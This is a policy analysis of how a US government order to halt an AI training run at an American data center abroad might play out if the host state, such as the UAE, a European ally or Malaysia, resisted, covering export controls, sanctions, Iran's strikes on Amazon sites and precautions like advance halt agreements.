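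The strongest American leverage is probably control over future chip exports. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. If the Emirati government seized the chips planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, it would gain about as many as G42 would receive in a year and put the allocation for every later year at risk.

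A chip embargo works slowly. A cluster can run for months on the parts it has, so the threat matters mainly to a government still deciding whether to seize the site. Once the government has seized it, an embargo can't stop a training run that has only weeks left.

Sanctions work faster. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. The Treasury can go further and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block a company's property and cut it off from dollar payments. Banks in other countries usually comply because they need access to dollars. The United States could sanction the manager of a seized site, the site's new customers or the local utility.

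The United States could also freeze the host state's money. It froze roughly $12 billion of Iranian assets in 1979, which gave it something to exchange for the American hostages in Tehran. The Gulf states have far more than that invested in America. The Commerce Department's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, although a figure that large probably includes other holdings or pledges. Freezing that money would hurt American companies that were counting on it, and every other foreign government with savings in New York would notice.

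American protection matters most to the Gulf states, which are within range of Iranian missiles and drones. The UAE has been a US "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024. An American president could delay weapons deliveries or withdraw air defenses, but that would also put American bases and shipping at risk.

Washington can also withhold AI models and updates, which is the quickest measure. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, users around the world lost them almost immediately. A host whose ministries and companies relied on American models could lose those as well as the disputed run. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the department has since removed a control on exports of model weights that it had never enforced. This makes the legal route slightly less direct, but the department could still send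 a company an individual letter, as it did to Anthropic.

### What the host could withhold

A host government can pressure a data center's operator in many ways short of seizure. It can refuse permits for the next building, hold spare parts at customs, or send inspectors every week. In the Gulf, where most workers are foreigners, it can also cancel the residence permits of the operator's staff. Each of these steps would slow the site down, and the government could describe it as ordinary administration. The government could back up any of them by threatening to cut off the electricity.

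The UAE has financial leverage that few host states have. It has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). These firms have influence in Washington and would want the dispute settled. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, most of which it can presumably still withhold.

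Shares that a host government already owns are less useful. A minority investor can't make OpenAI ignore a halt order, and a government that sold its shares during a crisis would probably lose money. Washington could also freeze the shares before the sale. The threat to invest no more money is more credible, because AI companies constantly need new capital and the host loses nothing by keeping its cash.

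The site's value as leverage depends on how much computing the company has elsewhere. If the company can move its customers from Abu Dhabi to Texas within a week, the host gains little by holding the building. Brookings compares the danger to that posed by the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, but notes that AI infrastructure is unlikely to become that concentrated. Still, a single foreign site with a fifth of a company's computing would be very hard to replace quickly.

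### The Gulf agreements of 2025 and what followed

The United States and the UAE announced an AI framework in May 2025. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, to bring its security rules closer to American ones, and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Both sides would then have assets at risk in a crisis, since the UAE could seize American-owned data centers on its territory and the United States could freeze Emirati-financed ones on its own.

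During Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia in May 2025, the kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to supply chips to Humain, a new state-owned AI company. In November 2025 the two governments signed an AI partnership and a defense agreement. The Commerce Department then approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain, the same amount it approved for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

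The published terms of both agreements cover investment, chip supply and diversion to third countries, but not who could order a computation to stop. Private terms may exist, and specialists are unsure how far the deals depend on one another. "We don't know what all of the considerations are," Hdeel Abdelhady, an export control lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export controls on the UAE, citing among other reasons the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The UAE joined a favored export group of mostly close allies. According to *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, and Saudi Arabia is not in the group. Saudi buyers still need licenses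 for advanced chips.

Emirati government agencies can now receive those chips without a license. So can G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, as listed in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* (2026). Everyone else in the UAE needs a license, even for a transfer between local companies.

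If an Emirati ministry seized an American company's chips, the transfer itself might not violate the licensing rule, because the ministry would be on the approved list. A state-owned company such as a utility would need a license, because the exemption for government agencies does not cover the companies they own. The Commerce Department wrote the exemption for ordinary trade and could withdraw it as soon as a seizure began, so the exemption would give the UAE little protection against later penalties.

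#### The demand that G42 become American

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become "U.S. companies" or the Commerce Department approves them again. The rule does not define "U.S. companies", which might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American owner, or something in between. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it. The expiry date at least gives Washington a regular chance to ask for more.

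If G42 became an American company, the change could matter a great deal for a halt order, because Washington could send the order to the probable owner of the chips at Stargate UAE as well as to the operators. The UAE would then have to defy the home state of its own national AI company to keep the run going. The change would also hurt the UAE commercially, because G42 sells governments in the region computing that is supposed to be free of American jurisdiction. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks American ownership would "fatally compromise" that pitch.

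Vernon's theory describes host states that demand new terms after a foreign investor has built. Here the investor's home state, the United States, is demanding new terms, because the UAE has already committed to an enormous campus and needs American chips to fill it.

### The measures of November 2026

The Commerce Department's new rule on advanced chips took effect on November 19, three days after the department filed it for publication. The department's export control office, BIS (2026), said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting computing power in third countries when they could not lawfully buy the chips.

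Under the BIS rule, a data center needs a license to provide Chinese customers with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the share would be smaller with newer chips. A host that seized a large site could therefore rent almost none of it to Chinese customers without a license. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one.

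Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also binds whoever holds the chips later, even a company that took no part in the original purchase. That would include a manager appointed by the host government. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, so what happened at one data center could hurt the host's other industries.

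It is uncertain whether the department has this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that the export rules did not cover providing computing as a service, and that the department supported a bill to extend its powers. An American company ordered to halt a run could use that history in court. The history would be less useful to a host government, which would face penalties long before any ruling.

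#### Trump's threat of a tax

On November 20 Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centers in other countries, then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax." He said he was stopping the companies "because China will take all of them," according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He also said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

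Trump did not specify how his threatened tax on US companies building data centers overseas would work, which companies would pay it or when it would begin, Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He said his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland, but he did not name the company behind it. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, adds that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump did not say whether he would ask it to.

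He also did not explain what "take" meant. He could have meant that China would rent capacity in the data centers, win the business that American companies gave up, or obtain the machines with a host government's help. Nothing in his remarks shows that he meant host-state seizure, so they are poor evidence that the US government considers it likely.

The threat could still raise the risk of seizure. A host that expects more American data centers has a reason to treat the existing ones well. If Washington taxed new sites so heavily that companies stopped building abroad, hosts would have less future investment to lose and might value the existing sites more. The statement also fits badly with the July rule, which invited eight American companies to expand in the UAE.

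### Malaysia chooses to comply

A host may quickly side with Washington, as Malaysia did four days after Trump's remarks. The Commerce Department had added seven companies to the Entity List, most of them connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials had been investigating since 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China. On November 24 Malaysia's trade ministry said its investment agency would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

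The American listing barred the companies from buying advanced chips. Malaysia went further and discouraged its own businesses from dealing with them at all. The ministry said the country would not let itself become "a channel to circumvent export controls" (*Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, The Straits Times).

Malaysia had good reasons to cooperate. It has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in the Southeast Asian countries that the research firm DC Byte compared. Only 55 of its 117 approved projects had started operating, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, so many of the rest presumably still needed chips. The November rule had just made most of those chips subject to an American license. Malaysia already required permits to move advanced American chips out of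 the country and was drafting a law to make operators disclose their locations, large customers and chip imports.

This case supports Kobrin's finding about technology more than Vernon's account of mines. Malaysia already had the data centers on its territory, but it gave way because it wanted further shipments.

It is a mild test, though, because Malaysia gave up little by dropping the seven companies. They were private, several were foreign, and the government issued advice rather than a ban. Malaysia would lose far more if a halt order idled a site where one of its state funds had invested billions. It also has some leverage, since its factories package and test roughly 13% of the world's chips. But a government willing to cut off local companies within days of an American listing seems unlikely to seize an American cluster for the sake of a training run.

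### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Third parties can also interfere with a site. On March 1, 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf in response to the American and Israeli strikes, and its drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was attacked deliberately because it supported American forces, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

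Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems then damaged some of the equipment. Customers across the region had outages. Repairs after such an attack take much longer than restarting a computing job, because engineers have to restore safe power, check wet equipment and replace what no longer works. A replacement for a large transformer can take more than two years to arrive.

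About a month later, Iran threatened to strike Stargate UAE as well. It did not carry out the threat, but the Emirati government's plan to spread the campus over smaller and partly underground sites suggests it took the danger seriously.

Iran's strikes show that a government can disable a data center it cannot control. Iran did not need to hit the chips, because damage to power and cooling is enough to take a large cluster offline. A host or home state that was losing a dispute could do the same by sabotage, perhaps by wrecking the pumps or transformers. It would lose the use of the site along with the other side, so sabotage makes sense only for a government that fears the model more than it wants the hardware.

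Such an attack is also a poor substitute for a halt order, because it would stop every other service in the building, could kill people, and would not destroy a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud data centers, so the strikes are only indirect evidence of how well an AI cluster would withstand an attack. An AI cluster would probably be more fragile because of its liquid cooling and dense power equipment.

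A host that seized an American site would also have to protect it. Much of the Gulf's air defense depends on American weapons and warning systems, and Brookings notes that no agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety. A site within range of Iran might be more exposed after a seizure than before.

### How three kinds of host compare

The table compares the UAE, a large EU country such as France or Germany, and Malaysia. It assumes that Washington has ordered a halt and the host wants the run to continue.

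| | Gulf partner | European ally | Southeast Asian host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Strong, since the state has money in the site and wants its own AI industry | Moderate, stronger if public services use the site | Weak, since most sites serve foreign tenants |
| Physical means | Very strong, as state-linked companies may own the building and the power supply | Strong, with capable police and utilities | Strong |
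| Legal means | Few practical limits on the ruler | Courts, requisition and blocking statutes, all open to challenge | Broad powers after a declared emergency |
| Engineers | Some, mostly foreign | Many | Fewer with experience of very large clusters |
| Main cost | Chips, American protection and assets in the United States | Chips, the NATO alliance and American cloud services | Chips, exports and planned data centers |
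| Main counter-leverage | Capital and military bases | A large market and suppliers of chipmaking machines | Chip packaging and testing |
| Likely first move | Quiet pressure through the local partner | A lawsuit or a formal order to keep providing service | Compliance |

The UAE could take physical control most easily, but it would also have the most to fear afterwards because few other states depend on Washington for both chips and protection from a nearby enemy. It would probably negotiate with the operators and the White House to keep the run going, and lock the operators out only if those talks failed.

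A European government is more likely to resist openly because it can use the courts and fears less for its survival. The European Union can also answer economic pressure with its own trade restrictions, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Still, the 1982 pipeline dispute is a better guide to European behavior than the takeover of British Steel. A European government would probably order a local subsidiary to honor a contract but would hesitate to expel an American owner.

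These are judgments about ordinary political interests. Any kind of government might act differently if it believed Washington was halting the run to keep a decisive technology for itself.

### The arguments for and against building abroad

American companies have practical reasons to build data centers abroad. Users get faster answers from a nearby data center, some countries require companies to process data locally, and several sites are more reliable than one. Foreign governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and Gulf investors bring capital that AI companies need.

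Opposition at home adds to the pressure. Bragg, citing Ballotpedia, reports that American voters chose to limit data center development in 52 of the 53 local and state ballot measures they decided on the subject through November 2026. But Brookings notes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries do, so the shortage of places to build may be less severe than companies suggest.

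There is also a strategic argument for letting American companies build abroad. A host that builds on American chips needs American licenses, and the UAE and Malaysia have both changed their behavior to keep them. If Washington kept its companies at home, those countries would probably buy what they could from China, and no American company would be there to obey a halt order.

Each large American data center abroad gives the host government a say in American AI policy. The United States may end up defending buildings it would never have chosen to defend, and moving the work elsewhere during a dispute would be slow and expensive. The case for building abroad is strongest for serving models to local users and much weaker for the most advanced training runs, which don't have to be near users and would be the most likely target of an order to halt work.

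### Precautions before a crisis

A government's simplest precaution is to restrict which work companies do abroad. It could require them to train their most capable models at home or in a few allied countries, and let them serve finished models almost anywhere. A host that seized a serving site would then have no training run to continue.

A host state that seized a data center might get a finished model, because a site that serves a model has to hold weights its machines can read. A rule meant to limit the damage from seizure would therefore also have to cover the most capable finished models. Companies could keep those models at home and accept slower answers for foreign users, or serve them abroad only on machines that lock when they lose contact with the operator. The host would then depend on a connection that Washington could close, and many of these governments are trying to escape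 that dependence.

Political-risk insurance compensates an investor if a government expropriates its property or war damages it. Companies can buy it from private insurers, the World Bank Group or the US International Development Finance Corporation. After paying, the insurer takes over the investor's claim against the host government. A government may be less willing to seize a site if it knows it would then owe money to the World Bank or the US government.

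The insurance amounts are small relative to the cost of a large data center. The American corporation has offered cover of up to $1 billion for a project, about an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will cost. Insurers also tend to wait months before they accept that a loss of control is permanent, so a policy might not cover a short requisition. Many policies exclude losses that the owner provoked, so a company would want its policy to state that obeying a halt order is not provocation.

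An advance agreement on halts would address the dispute itself. The nuclear agreement that the United States and the UAE brought into force in 2009 is a loose precedent. It lets the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment it has supplied if the UAE tests a nuclear weapon or abandons international inspections. The two governments agreed on these terms before either had a reason to dispute them.

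A similar agreement for AI would have to settle at least four points:

- who can call a halt, and what evidence they must show the other government
- what happens to the latest checkpoint
- what the host receives for the idle machines
- how each government confirms that the run has stopped in both countries

The checkpoint is the hardest of these. The company could encrypt it and split the key between the two governments, so that neither could resume the run without the other. That would reassure Washington about Abu Dhabi, but Abu Dhabi would still worry about a second copy in the United States, so it would probably want inspections there as well.

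Compensation may be easier. Washington could let the host use the chips for other work during a halt, or guarantee it the same amount of computing at another site. Either offer would cost less than a dispute over a multibillion-dollar cluster, and would let the host's officials show the people who paid for the cluster that they got something in return. Host governments have the most influence over such terms before they approve the site, and Washington before it approves the chips, so both have reason to negotiate before the first machines arrive.
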